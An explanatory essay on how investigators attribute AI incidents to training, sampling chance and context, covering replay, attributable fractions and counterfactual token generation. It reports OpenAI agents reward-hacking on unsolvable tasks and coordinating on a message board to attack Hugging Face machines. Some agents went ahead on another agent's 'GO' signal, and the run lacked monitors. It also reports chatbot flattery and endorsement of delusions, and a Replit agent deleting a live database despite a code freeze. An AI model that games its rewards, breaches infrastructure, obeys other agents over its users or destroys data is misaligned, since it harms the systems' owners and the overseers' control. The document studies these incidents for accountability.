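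This explanation has the same form as the one for the goblins, but weaker support. OpenAI shows the behavior rising and gives examples in which it earned a reward, but does not report comparing the rewards for cheating and honest attempts across many tasks. It also says only that the reinforcement "may have contributed" to what the research model did later. Nobody outside the company has checked this explanation. OpenAI allowed an independent investigation by two staff members of METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. But *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) does not cover how the behavior arose in training.

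The conditions are better documented. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22% of them, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Dividing each share by the number of tasks behind it, as with the goblins, shows how strong the concentration was:

(93 / 198) / (7 / 700) ≈ 47

An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as one that some model had solved. OpenAI had let some agents reason at far greater length than its products permit, and agents with larger reasoning allowances joined the board more often. A model with the same training, working on solvable tasks with an ordinary allowance, would have had much less reason to cheat and less time to find the other agents.

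On July 8, one agent posted a request for help after spending hours on a task it had concluded was impossible. That message started the main board, and within a few hours more than 50 agents were using it. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched eventually used the board, and that about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack accelerated, over 90% joined in.

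A few percent of all the agents joined, compared with over 90% of those on the board at the critical time. Reading the board probably explains much of the difference, but not all of it, since most of the agents that found the board were already looking for a way to cheat.

That first request explains why these agents met where they did better than it explains why they met at all. Other agents had begun exchanging messages by a different route several hours earlier, and agents had built a similar board during training in May. Without this request, another board might well have served the same purpose.

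A misunderstanding kept the attack going. Many agents already had the answer they needed but expected the scoring program to reject it because of how they had obtained it. They hoped to find information about the scoring at Hugging Face. OpenAI's version of the program made no such check, and OpenAI says the agents' efforts did not raise their scores. Explaining why the attack continued requires both a general tendency toward reward hacking and the agents' mistake about this particular test, which they had picked up from published material and passed on to one another.

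OpenAI also ran the test without protections that it gives its customers: the production system prompts, the automatic review of risky actions, and the monitors that read an agent's reasoning. OpenAI says that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. People had also missed earlier chances to intervene. On June 27, staff traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using a message board, but advised that there was no need to stop it.

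After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. With the production system prompt and surrounding software, the rate could fall more than 100-fold. This is the clearest evidence here that setting matters, because the comparison changes the setting but not the training. However, the technical report calls the experiments preliminary, OpenAI does not publish the starting rate, and the prompt and the software changed together. The figure also measures a change in a tendency, so it makes it likely that production settings would have prevented many of the break-in attempts, but it does not show what would have happened on July 8 with those settings in place.

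OpenAI attributes the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", naming the impossible tasks, the models' persistence and the messages between agents. This combination helps explain why the break-in happened in July and on this test, but "rare" is more doubtful. In the technical report's timeline, agents set up message boards in May and again in July, and took administrator control of an internal system in June. Only the scale of the Hugging Face attack was new, and the tendencies OpenAI describes would make further intrusions on that scale more likely wherever similar conditions came together.

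Even in these conditions, the agents' behavior varied. OpenAI quotes several that read the board and refused to take part, one of which called the activity "clearly unethical". In a small sample, Wijk and colleagues found that agents often recognized that their behavior was unintended and sometimes questioned whether it was ethical, but these doubts rarely changed what they did. The researchers describe one agent that declined entirely and another that carried on but avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines.

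In another case, an agent had stopped because its instructions did not cover Hugging Face. A second agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first went ahead. The sequence suggests that the message led the first agent to proceed, though only running it again without the message could test that. Training was largely the same for this agent and those that refused, as it was for the sober and flattering replies in the chat about mania. The agents' different decisions must therefore have come from what each had read and written up to that point, or from chance in sampling.

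## What chance adds when an output is sampled

Chance enters when the software picks each token. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes one such choice by a customer-service agent in a refund dispute. The agent has four possible next steps, each a single token in the example: look up the order, escalate the case, ask a clarifying question, or deny the request.

### From scores to a token

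The model first gives each token a score. The software then turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of a token = exp(its score / T) / (sum of exp(score / T) over all tokens)

T is the temperature, a setting chosen by whoever runs the model. At T = 1, the exponentials of the four scores are 12.18, 3.86, 2.72 and 0.37, which add up to about 19.13. The probability of looking up the order is therefore 12.18/19.13, or 64%. A lower temperature favors the top-scoring token more heavily, and a higher one spreads the probability more evenly.

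| Next step | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.5 | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate the case | 1.35 | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask a question | 1.0 | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny the request | −1.0 | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

Next, the software draws a random number between 0 and 1. At T = 1, a number below 0.637 selects the lookup, 0.637 to 0.839 selects escalation, 0.839 to 0.981 selects the question, and anything higher selects denial. Two identical customers can therefore get different results, such as a lookup on a draw of 0.50 and a denial on a draw of 0.99. Some systems discard unlikely tokens before drawing. If this one kept only the top three, it could never deny the request at this step.

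Each chosen token changes the scores of the tokens after it. In ChatGPT's answer about mania, for example, reassurance was probably much more likely after the "But" of "But you're here" than before it. A different token there might have led to a question about the man's insight. In an agent, one token can also change an action, and the result of that action affects later steps.

The random numbers usually come from an algorithm that produces a fixed sequence from a starting value called the seed. With the same seed and the same probabilities, the software picks the same tokens. The draw is chance in the sense that the seed is unrelated to the user or the subject. Philosophers disagree about whether a chance outcome can be explained.

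### Different answers at temperature zero

The same request can produce different texts even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the highest-scoring token. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent an open model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at this setting and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 went on to say that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York", and the other eight said "New York City".

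Rounding can change a model's output. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. A user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is. The differences are tiny, but they can change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which a token's score slipped from 24.625 to 24.5 at the 280th step, which put another token ahead and changed the rest of the text. The rounding difference in that case came from the attention software, not from the batch.

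Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 texts came out identical. Later that month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a deterministic mode for SGLang, a program for running models on servers. vLLM, a similar program, now has one too, but vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes it as a beta feature that operators must switch on.

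Speed has been the main obstacle. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *Detent* that the deterministic modes of these two programs took between 1.67 and 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings. Their method took only 1.04 to 1.17 times as long, so the slowdown may soon matter much less, but most systems still run without such protection. In the same study, changing only the load altered standard SGLang's answers to 33 of 1,319 math problems.

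Caching, like batching, can make outputs vary. Servers cache intermediate results from text they have processed and reuse them when the same text comes up again. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) measured the effect on 80 multi-step tasks, with requests sent one at a time at temperature zero. Without reuse, repeated runs matched in every token. For one small model, reuse changed the output in 37.4% of tasks, or 82.5% when the model's weights were compressed to four bits. When the researchers restored the cache to its earlier state, the output repeated exactly.

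### What an exact replay needs

Xin and colleagues treat an output as the result of the prompt, the seed, the model, the serving setup and whatever else the server is handling. Hydari and Iqbal add what an agent needs, such as recorded tool results. Together, these suggest that an exact replay of an incident needs:

- the full context as the model received it
- the exact model version, the temperature and any rule for discarding unlikely tokens
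- the seed, or the state of the random number generator
- the serving software, its version and the hardware
- the state of the cache and the make-up of the batch, unless the server's outputs don't depend on them

A transcript like the one Shah and Morrin studied covers only part of the first item. The company that ran the model may have more, but only if it kept a record. Some commercial services let customers set a seed, but Hydari and Iqbal note that these services may promise only a best effort to repeat the output.

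A perfect replay would return the same answer every time, whether that answer had a 90% chance or a one-in-a-million chance, so it would not show how likely the harmful answer was. To estimate that, an investigator has to give the model the same context many times with different seeds and count the harmful answers. These re-runs require the original context, model version and settings, but not the original seed or batch.

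### When the harmful answer does not come back

Suppose a harmful answer had a 12% chance in its context, the same as the trained model's rate of flattery on prompt A. The probability that five re-runs all miss it is

0.88⁵ ≈ 0.53

An investigator who tries five times will therefore fail to reproduce a real problem slightly more than half the time. They would need 24 re-runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the answer at least once. They would need about 900 to have the same chance of seeing an answer that appears about 0.33% of the time, like flattery on prompt C.

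Five clean re-runs are still weak evidence. If the chance were 4%, as it was on prompt A before training, all five would be clean 82% of the time. That is about 1.5 times as often as with a 12% chance, so the result only slightly favors the lower figure. At the usual 95% confidence level, five clean re-runs rule out only chances above about 45%. A developer that says it could not reproduce an answer should therefore state how many times it tried and with what settings.

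An investigator might set the temperature to zero to make the results easier to repeat, but that can hide the behavior under investigation. The refund agent denies the request 1.9% of the time at T = 1 and never at T = 0, however many times someone runs it.

### Why re-runs look milder

People investigate a conversation because something in it went wrong, and an unlucky sample may be part of the reason. A re-run is a new sample that wasn't selected for bad luck, so on average it will look milder than the incident even if the model hasn't changed.

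The trained model flatters users in 12% of its replies to prompt A and about 77% of its replies to prompt B. If users send both prompts equally often and someone collects every flattering reply, about 86% of the collection will come from prompt B. If the collector then reruns the prompt behind each collected reply, about 68% of the new replies will be flattering, down from 100%. Across all conversations, collected or not, the rate is about 44%. The reruns therefore understate the flattery in the collected replies and overstate how often the model flatters users in general.

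Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, ran a large test of this kind on real conversations. They obtained chat transcripts from people who reported psychological harm related to their chatbot use, such as delusional thinking. They divided the transcripts into overlapping stretches of up to 20 messages and looked for 16 chatbot behaviors, such as endorsing a delusion or claiming to be sentient. For each behavior, they started with the 10% of stretches where it was most common, lowering the cutoff for rare behaviors, and checked by hand that the behavior was present. This left 589 different conversation histories from 18 people, containing 12,591 messages.

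For every user message in a history, the researchers gave a model the original conversation up to that point and had it write one reply. The next test used the original chatbot's reply instead of the new one. Another model, GPT-5.1, judged whether each new reply showed the behavior, using a method that had matched human labels about 78% of the time in earlier work.

When Moore and colleagues re-ran the histories with GPT-4o, the harmful behaviors were a little over half as common as in the original transcripts.

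| Category | Original transcripts | Re-run GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 62.2% | 35.5% |
| Delusional content | 86.2% | 50.3% |
| Claims of a personal relationship | 67.0% | 36.0% |
| Facilitating harm | 11.7% | 6.7% |

Moore and colleagues say they expected this because they had deliberately selected harmful conversations. If every reply independently had a 50% chance of containing delusional content, then across many stretches of ten replies, about 77% of the replies in the worst tenth of stretches would contain it purely by luck. Re-running those stretches would bring the figure back to 50%. Real replies are not independent, but selection could plausibly account for much of the gap.

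Selection should also make good behavior less common in the re-runs than in the original replies, since the researchers chose some histories because the chatbot had discouraged violence or self-harm. The evidence is mixed. GPT-4o discouraged violence in 7.2% of the re-runs, compared with 19.1% of the original replies, but the rates for self-harm were similar, at 30.0% and 28.0%.

Moore and colleagues also suggest that the original chatbots may have had system prompts, memories from other chats or other context that the re-runs lacked, and that the model versions may have differed. The re-runs used a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, five months before the update that OpenAI withdrew. Only 64% of the original replies are known to have come from any version of GPT-4o, and the model behind another 26% is unknown. If missing context or a different version explains much of the gap, the re-runs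 understate how these chatbots behave in real use. The switch from a chat product to the API is a less obvious explanation, because Kirgis and colleagues found GPT-4o more harmful through the API than on the ChatGPT website.

The length of the conversation matters too. Most of the re-runs left out the messages before the selected excerpt. In a separate experiment with GPT-5.4, the researchers restored earlier messages. With 350 more messages, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm after a user had expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. After the researchers adjusted for how often the earlier replies had already shown the behavior in question, each additional 100 messages raised delusional content by about 4 percentage points and claims of a relationship by about 6, with no clear effect on sycophancy. A re-run from a short excerpt may therefore look milder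 partly because the excerpt is short.

A random sample of histories from the same 18 people would help separate these explanations. If selection were the only cause, the original replies and the re-runs should show about the same rates in that sample. A remaining gap would suggest missing context or a different model version. Neither comparison would show how likely any particular harmful reply was, because the researchers drew only one new reply for each message.

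### A hundred million conversations

A very small chance can still produce many incidents. Suppose a training change raises the risk of a certain harm from 1 to 3 per million conversations, and people have 100 million conversations with the model. That is a modest number for a product with as many users as ChatGPT. The expected number of cases rises from 100 to 300:

100,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 100
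100,000,000 × 3/1,000,000 = 300

If the conversations are independent, the actual count will usually be between about 80 and 120 at the old risk and between about 265 and 335 at the new one, so a full count would clearly show the increase. Even at the old risk, the probability of no cases is less than 1 in 10⁴³, which means that at least one incident was nearly certain. No particular incident was nearly certain, however, because even at the new risk each conversation had a 99.9997% chance of ending without this harm.

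Testing before release would probably miss a risk this small. In 10,000 test conversations, the developer would have a 97% chance of seeing no cases, and it would need about a million for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. After release, the extra 200 cases would show up in the total, but no one could tell from it which of the 300 people would have been harmed anyway.

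## How probable it is that a training change produced a given output

In the example of 100 million conversations, a training change raised the number of people harmed from 100 to 300. The chance that the change caused the harm to any one of the 300 could be two in three, but that figure requires assumptions that the counts alone cannot support.

### The share of cases above the old rate

The two-thirds is an attributable fraction, a measure from epidemiology, the study of disease in populations. It is the share of cases in excess of what the old rate would have produced:

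attributable fraction = 1 − old rate / new rate

The attributable fraction depends only on the ratio of the new rate to the old one, so a percentage rise is enough to calculate it. Use of "goblin" rose 175% after the GPT-5.1 launch, making the new rate 2.75 times the old one, so the attributable fraction is 1 − 1/2.75, or about 64%. The 52% rise in "gremlin" gives 1 − 1/1.52, or about 34%.

These figures compare ChatGPT before and after a launch, and users may have asked for different things in the two periods. If more of them were writing fantasy stories after the launch, some of the extra goblins came from their requests rather than the new model.

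The 64% also applies to GPT-5.1 as a whole, not specifically to the reward for the Nerdy personality, since the two releases may have differed in many ways. It can't be divided up by calculating a fraction for each change, because those fractions need not add up to the total. The reward gaps of two signals add, so their effects on the odds multiply. Suppose two rewards each triple the odds of a rare behavior and together raise its rate about ninefold. Removing either one would cut the rate by about two-thirds, so each has an attributable fraction of about 67%. The two fractions add up to 133%, although the rewards together account for only 89% of the cases, because the cases that needed both rewards are counted twice. *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions* (Greenland and Robins, 1988) describes the same pattern for lung cancer in people exposed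 to both asbestos and cigarette smoke, where the fractions add up to more than one.

An overall figure also averages over very different contexts. PC Gamer reported OpenAI's figures comparing GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.2 for each ChatGPT personality.

| Personality | Change in mentions of "goblin" | Attributable fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881% | 97% |
| Quirky | +737% | 88% |
| Friendly | +265% | 73% |
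| Default | +64% | 39% |
| Efficient, Professional | fell | no excess |

Nearly all the goblins in Nerdy replies were in excess of the old rate, but most of those in Default replies were not.

### From a share to a probability

For a single incident, the relevant quantity is the probability of necessity. Given that the cause was present and the outcome occurred, this is the probability that the outcome would not have occurred without the cause. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, worked out how closely rates can determine it. Suppose the comparison is randomized, or at least unconfounded, meaning that no other factor affects both who is exposed to the cause and who has the outcome. If the new rate is higher than the old one, the probability of necessity is

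- at least (new − old) / new
- at most 1 or (1 − old) / new, whichever is smaller

The lower limit is the attributable fraction.

Both limits come from counting the occasions on which both models would flatter. Suppose a user sends prompt A on 100 occasions. The trained model flatters on 12 of them, and the starting model would have flattered on 4. If all 4 are among the 12, the other 8 cases of flattery would not have happened without the training change, so the probability of necessity is 8/12, or about 0.67. If none of the 4 are among the 12, none of the 12 would have happened without the change, and the probability is 1.

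On prompt B, the trained model flatters on about 77 of 100 occasions and the starting model on 50. These add up to 127, so both models must flatter on at least 27 of the same occasions. At most 50 of the trained model's 77 flattering outputs therefore needed the training change, a probability of 0.65. If the overlap is as large as possible, with all 50 occasions shared, only 27 of the 77 needed it, a probability of 0.35.

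| Prompt | Old rate | New rate | Probability of necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 12% | 0.67 to 1 |
| B | 50% | about 77% | 0.35 to 0.65 |
| C | 0.1% | about 0.33% | 0.69 to 1 |

Where flattery was already common, any one flattering reply is less likely to have depended on the training change. Training added more flattering replies to prompt B, so a developer trying to reduce the total should still care more about that prompt. But a user who got a flattering reply to prompt A has a better case for blaming the training.

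The upper limit falls below 1 only when the old and new rates add up to more than 1, so for a rare harm it is always 1. Rates can therefore show that a training change was probably necessary for a rare harm, but never that it was probably unnecessary. Even for the Default personality, where the attributable fraction is only 0.39, the probability that the newer model was needed for a particular goblin could be anywhere from 0.39 to 1.

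The lower limit is the exact answer if the cause never prevents the outcome, a condition that Tian and Pearl call monotonicity. For prompt A, this means that the trained model flatters the user on every occasion when the starting model would have. That is unlikely to hold for a real update that changes a model in many ways at once. Without monotonicity, the fraction is only a minimum, so courts that have required a doubled risk before assigning responsibility have used a cautious standard.

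Confounding can distort the estimate more. Tian and Pearl illustrate this with an invented lawsuit over a drug. In a randomized trial, 16 of every 1,000 patients given the drug died, compared with 14 of every 1,000 who did not get it, so the attributable fraction is only 12.5%. Outside the trial, patients chose for themselves, and equal numbers took the drug and went without it. Of every 1,000 users, 2 died, compared with 28 of every 1,000 non-users.

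The drug killed both users who died, even though it looks protective outside the trial. According to the trial, 14 in 1,000 people would die if nobody took the drug, which is 28 of these 2,000. The 28 non-users who died account for all of those expected deaths, so both users who died would have lived without the drug, and the probability of necessity for them is 100%.

Users of a chat product also make their own choices, such as which personality or model to use. A test that assigned personalities at random would measure the effect on users in general, which might differ from the effect on those who would have chosen Nerdy. A developer with both randomized tests and records of ordinary use could combine them, as in the drug example, and learn more than from either alone.

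### Cases that would have happened later

The probability of necessity concerns whether an outcome would have happened at all. Greenland and Robins point out that a cause can also make an outcome happen sooner. They call a case an excess case if it would not have occurred by the end of the study without the exposure. Their wider category of etiologic, or caused, cases includes every case to which the exposure contributed, even if the person would have fallen ill later anyway.

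In their example, 24 former military personnel develop leukemia within 20 years of being near a nuclear weapons test, when 18 would have done so without the radiation. The six excess cases are 25% of the total. The radiation may have given six people leukemia and had no effect on the other 18, in which case it caused 25% of the cases. Or it may have made everyone's leukemia develop five years early, in which case it caused all 24, but only six of them would otherwise have developed after the 20-year cutoff.

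The counts are the same in both versions, so a larger study would not show which is right. Deciding between them requires knowing how radiation produces leukemia. Rates alone can therefore identify excess cases, but not the cases an exposure caused.

The same problem can arise in a long conversation. Suppose a user spends 100 turns describing a grand theory. The old model endorses the theory by the end in 90% of such conversations, usually around turn 60. The new model endorses it just as often, but usually around turn 5. A developer who counts only conversations with an endorsement will find no excess, even though the new model typically exposes people to 55 more turns of encouragement. When timing matters, Greenland and Robins suggest measuring the change in timing, for example as years of life lost. The equivalent here would be how many turns earlier the endorsement came.

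According to *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, courts count an exposure as a cause if, without it, the outcome would have happened later or not at all. This standard includes every case the exposure caused, so an attributable fraction can understate the probability of causation. Yet Greenland (1999), in *Relation of probability of causation to relative risk and doubling dose*, reported that expert witnesses had treated the two as equal so often that the error had entered precedents and legislation.

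### How to pair two models' random draws

The limits for prompt A don't narrow to a single value because the answer depends on how the two models' random draws are paired. Timing is not an issue with a single reply to a fixed prompt, and confounding is not an issue because the investigator decides which model gets the prompt.

Suppose that a random number between 0 and 1 decides whether each model flatters. The trained model flatters when its number is below 0.12. There are several ways to give the starting model a 4% rate:

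- It uses the same number and flatters below 0.04. Whenever it would flatter, the trained model does too, so the probability of necessity is 8/12, or 0.67.
- It uses a separate number. Whatever the trained model drew, the starting model has a 96% chance of giving a plain reply, so the probability is 0.96.
- It uses the same number but flatters above 0.96. The two models never flatter on the same draw, so the probability is 1.

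For prompt B, the corresponding figures are 0.35, 0.50 and 0.65. More re-runs cannot show which pairing is right, because they measure only how often each model flatters, and those rates are the same in every version.

The problem becomes worse with more than two possible outcomes. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) describes four outcomes with probabilities of 25%, 25%, 30% and 20%, which a change turns into 0%, 25%, 25% and 50%. The sampler lays the outcomes end to end from 0 to 1, as in the refund example, and the second one occurs under the original probabilities. With the same random number, the change would have produced the third outcome if the sampler lists them in numerical order, but the fourth if it swaps the last two. The order doesn't affect any of the probabilities, and Oberst and Sontag conclude that choosing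 an order rests on assumptions that data cannot test.

Using separate draws can lead us to blame an update that changed nothing, although they may seem more realistic. If OpenAI had kept an older model in service, its reply to the man's question about mania would probably have been generated with different random numbers. But suppose an update changes nothing, and both models flatter in 4% of replies to prompt A. With separate draws, the probability that the update was necessary for a flattering reply is still 0.96, because a new draw would avoid flattery 96% of the time. That figure measures bad luck rather than any effect of the update. With shared draws the probability is 0, which is correct because the two models would give the same reply.

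*Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about comparing models. When two identical copies of a model share the same random draws, their outputs no longer differ by chance. Sharing draws changes which outputs are paired, but not how often each model produces them. In the paper's tests on standard benchmarks, it reduced the number of samples needed to compare two models by up to 75%, so re-runs could also need fewer samples.

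For prompt A, 0.67 is therefore a more sensible figure than 0.96 for attributing the output to a training change. It still depends on a choice about what to hold fixed, and an investigator who reports it should say so.

### Replaying the same noise

Sharing one random number is simple when there are two outcomes. A model choosing among many thousands of tokens needs a more detailed rule, and researchers usually use Gumbel-max. The software draws a separate random number for each token from the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a long upper tail. It adds each number to that token's score and picks the token with the highest total. This produces exactly the same probabilities as the exponential formula for sampling at T = 1.

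To find out what another model would have picked, an investigator keeps the noise and replaces the scores. In the refund example, suppose that the noise on one occasion looks like this:

| Next step | Score | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.5 | −0.6 | 1.9 |
| Escalate the case | 1.35 | 0.2 | 1.55 |
| Ask a question | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| Deny the request | −1.0 | 3.2 | 2.2 |

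The agent denies the request. Suppose denial scored −2.0 before a training change and everything else was the same. Denial's total would have been 1.2, and the agent would have looked up the order instead, so the change was necessary for this denial. If the noise for denial had been 4.2, the agent would have denied the request with either score. Across all the noise values that lead the trained agent to deny the request, the change is necessary about 63% of the time.

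An investigator needs the random noise used to generate the original reply, which companies do not normally publish. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz et al., 2024) saves the state of the random number generator at each token, which takes little memory and makes it possible to recreate the noise later. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete et al., 2024) instead samples noise from the values that would have led the model to write the original text. Because many values would have done so, repeating the process gives a range of possible alternative replies.

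Ravfogel and colleagues used this method to determine what a version of Llama 3 trained to follow instructions would have written in place of the original model. In one sentence, an Egyptian weightlifter became a squash player. They also edited a smaller model, GPT2-XL, to place the Louvre in Rome, and replayed 75 sentences in which the unedited model had placed it in Paris. With the noise held fixed, even this edit, which targeted a single fact, moved the museum to Rome in only 54.6% of the new sentences. The rest still placed it in Paris.

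Gumbel-max gives a single value instead of a range because it assumes counterfactual stability, which means that the observed outcome can change only to an alternative whose probability has risen relative to it. If a model picks X when X has a 60% chance and Y has 40%, and a change makes the chances 70% and 30%, the same noise must still produce X. Oberst and Sontag prove that, with two outcomes, stability implies monotonicity. If we treat prompt A as a single choice between flattery and a plain reply, Gumbel-max therefore always gives the lower limit, 0.67.

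In *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent-State Models*, Haugh and Singal (2022) argue that stability does not always rule out the alternatives it should. In their example, a treatment raises the chance of the best result from 50% to 60%, lowers the chance of a middling result from 30% to 20%, and leaves the chance of a bad result at 20%. Stability allows a patient who had the middling result without treatment to have the bad one with it, even if doctors know that the treatment never makes anyone worse. Haugh and Singal also show that Gumbel-max is not the only rule that satisfies stability. They prefer to calculate the full range of answers consistent with the known probabilities, and they apply this method to the case of a woman who died of breast cancer after her insurer stopped covering scans.

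Language models are easier to analyze than patients in one respect, because people wrote the sampler and can inspect it. Corvelo Benz and colleagues note that the default sampler in PyTorch, a widely used programming library, works by Gumbel-max. For a system that uses this sampler, the rule describes the actual software, so it doesn't have to be assumed as it would be for a natural process. If the company also saved the noise, there is a definite answer to what another model with the same vocabulary would have written with it.

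But that answer may not be very informative, because once two replies differ by a word, the same noise is used to choose later tokens in two different sentences. Chatzi and colleagues had a model write a story about a Captain Lyra who loses everyone she loves in pursuit of treasure. They then changed her name to Maeve and reused the same noise. The story began almost identically but ended with Maeve reunited with her lost love. They add that stability is no longer guaranteed if the system discards unlikely tokens before drawing one.

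The same token can also mean different things in different contexts. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent in a text game that meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. When the agent meets a lion instead, option 2 is to face the animal. Reusing the token noise from the first choice makes option 2 more likely again, even though that choice was cautious. The paper's method therefore carries over the meaning of the action, such as "cautious", rather than the token. The equivalent for an incident would be to classify whole replies as flattering or plain. The method needs only samples from the model, but it still relies on an assumption about how the randomness works.

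### Narrowing the range

Better information about the incident can narrow the limits without any assumption about pairing. *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki, 2012) derives tighter limits from measured characteristics of each case. In the earlier equal mix of prompts A and B, suppose the developer records only the overall rate of flattery, which rises from 27% to about 44%. The probability of necessity for a flattering reply picked at random is then between 0.39 and 1. If the developer also knows each prompt's rates, and that about 86% of the flattering replies answer prompt B, the upper limit falls to 0.70. If the developer knows that this reply answered prompt A, the range is 0.67 to 1.

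The most useful rates are therefore those for the incident's own context. An investigator who still has that context and both models can run each model on it many times. If the old model gave 20 flattering replies in 500 runs and the new one gave 60 in 500, the estimated lower limit on the probability that the training change produced the reply would be 0.67, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.46 to 0.80.

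In a long conversation, the context includes the new model's earlier replies. If the old model answers only the final message, it inherits any flattery in those replies, and the comparison leaves out whatever the training change did before that point. Chatzi and colleagues had a similar choice when they used a model to generate fictional census records and changed a person's sex. They could hold the other details fixed and measure the direct effect on income, or also let details such as occupation change and measure the total effect, which varied more. Measuring the total effect in a conversation means starting the old model early in the exchange, and someone then has to decide what the user would have written in response.

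Partial knowledge of how the causes are connected can also tighten the limits. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) uses it to rule out some of the possibilities that the rates leave open.

All of these comparisons treat the difference between two models as one cause. To blame one stage of training, an investigator needs to know how the model would behave without it, and training a large model again may be too expensive. In *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) estimate, without retraining, how a model's behavior would have changed if the updates from one stage had not occurred. Their calculation accounts for the data and details such as how the size of the updates changed during training. They used it to find and remove misleading patterns that models had learned in image classification and in detecting toxic text.

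If such estimates prove accurate for large chat models, the estimated rate without a stage could serve as the old rate in the limits above. In OpenAI's case, that might separate the effect of the Nerdy reward from that of the later fine-tuning on examples full of goblins. But for prompt A, even with the right stage removed, the probability that it produced the output could be anywhere from 0.67 to 1 until someone chose how to pair the draws.

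## Re-running an incident with one thing changed

An investigator can test whether a training change mattered by swapping the model while keeping the incident's context, or find out which part of the context mattered by changing one element of it while keeping the model. Either way, they run both versions many times and compare how often the harmful output appears.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to a coding mistake by Gemma 3, an open model from Google. A prompt asked the model to explain a script containing the function randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 replies, the model said that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when it actually returns numbers from 2 to 11. When the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, the model made this mistake in 1 of 30 replies.

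The limits on the probability of necessity apply here too, with the rate under the edited prompt as the old rate. The lower limit is 1 − 1/26, or about 0.96, so the pairing of random draws hardly matters. Someone with the full context of the man's chat about mania could do the same by deleting any notes ChatGPT had kept from his earlier chats and counting how often the answer still praised him.

Some edits are uninformative because they change several things at once, or because they change the output for no identifiable reason. For example, a trivial rewording of a prompt can change the name of a story's heroine from Sarah to Anna. Karvonen and colleagues filtered out such cases. They also treated only the measured changes as ground truth, because their AI investigator's written explanations were often persuasive but probably wrong in places.

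Examining a model's internal activity cannot yet replace running the edit. Karvonen and colleagues asked an AI model to predict from a transcript whether a given edit would change the target model's behavior. Three tools that read the target model's internal activity did not improve the predictions. Most of the behaviors were simple, so the tools might do better on more elaborate ones.

With agents, a change can seem to work only because the agent got a second try. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) correct for this in a simulated back office. They restore the office to its state before a chosen step, replace the agent's action with another, and let the agent continue five times. Then they replay the original action in the same way and subtract its success rate. They used 62 failures from which agents rarely recovered unaided. Of the 13 AI models that proposed replacements, the best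 raised the success rate by 51.3 points. For five of the failures, no model proposed a replacement that worked.

Fixing the outcome does not necessarily show what originally went wrong. A driver who took a wrong turn an hour ago can still reach the destination by turning correctly now.

### The Replit database

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to incidents whose original context is unavailable. The paper's system, ROGUE-AI, treats an incident report as a causal claim and rebuilds the incident to test that claim.

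Their main example is from July 2025, when a coding agent made by Replit deleted the live database of SaaStr, a company that used it. The user had declared a code freeze and had told the agent many times to change nothing without permission. According to the report, the agent's development work shared a database with the live site. Wang and colleagues split this claim into five parts:

- the task: fix a broken search in a demo application
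- the environment: a code repository under a freeze
- the hazard: tests that use the live database
- the action: running the tests
- the harm: the loss of live records

They built an offline copy in which running the tests wipes 1,206 records. They also built a matched control, a second copy that differs only in lacking the suspected cause. In the control, the tests use a temporary database. The effect of the hazard on a given model is

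P(harm, with the hazard) − P(harm, without the hazard)

The experimenters decide whether the hazard is present, so the comparison is unconfounded. After each session, a program checks whether the records still exist.

Current models wiped the records in about half of the sessions with the hazard and in none of the 15 control sessions. This supports the report's claim that a shared database can lead to such a deletion. But the rate varied widely between models. GPT-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model, wiped nothing in 60 further sessions with the hazard, so its rate is probably below about 6%. The replication therefore explains the original deletion only to the extent that Replit's agent behaved like the models that wiped the records.

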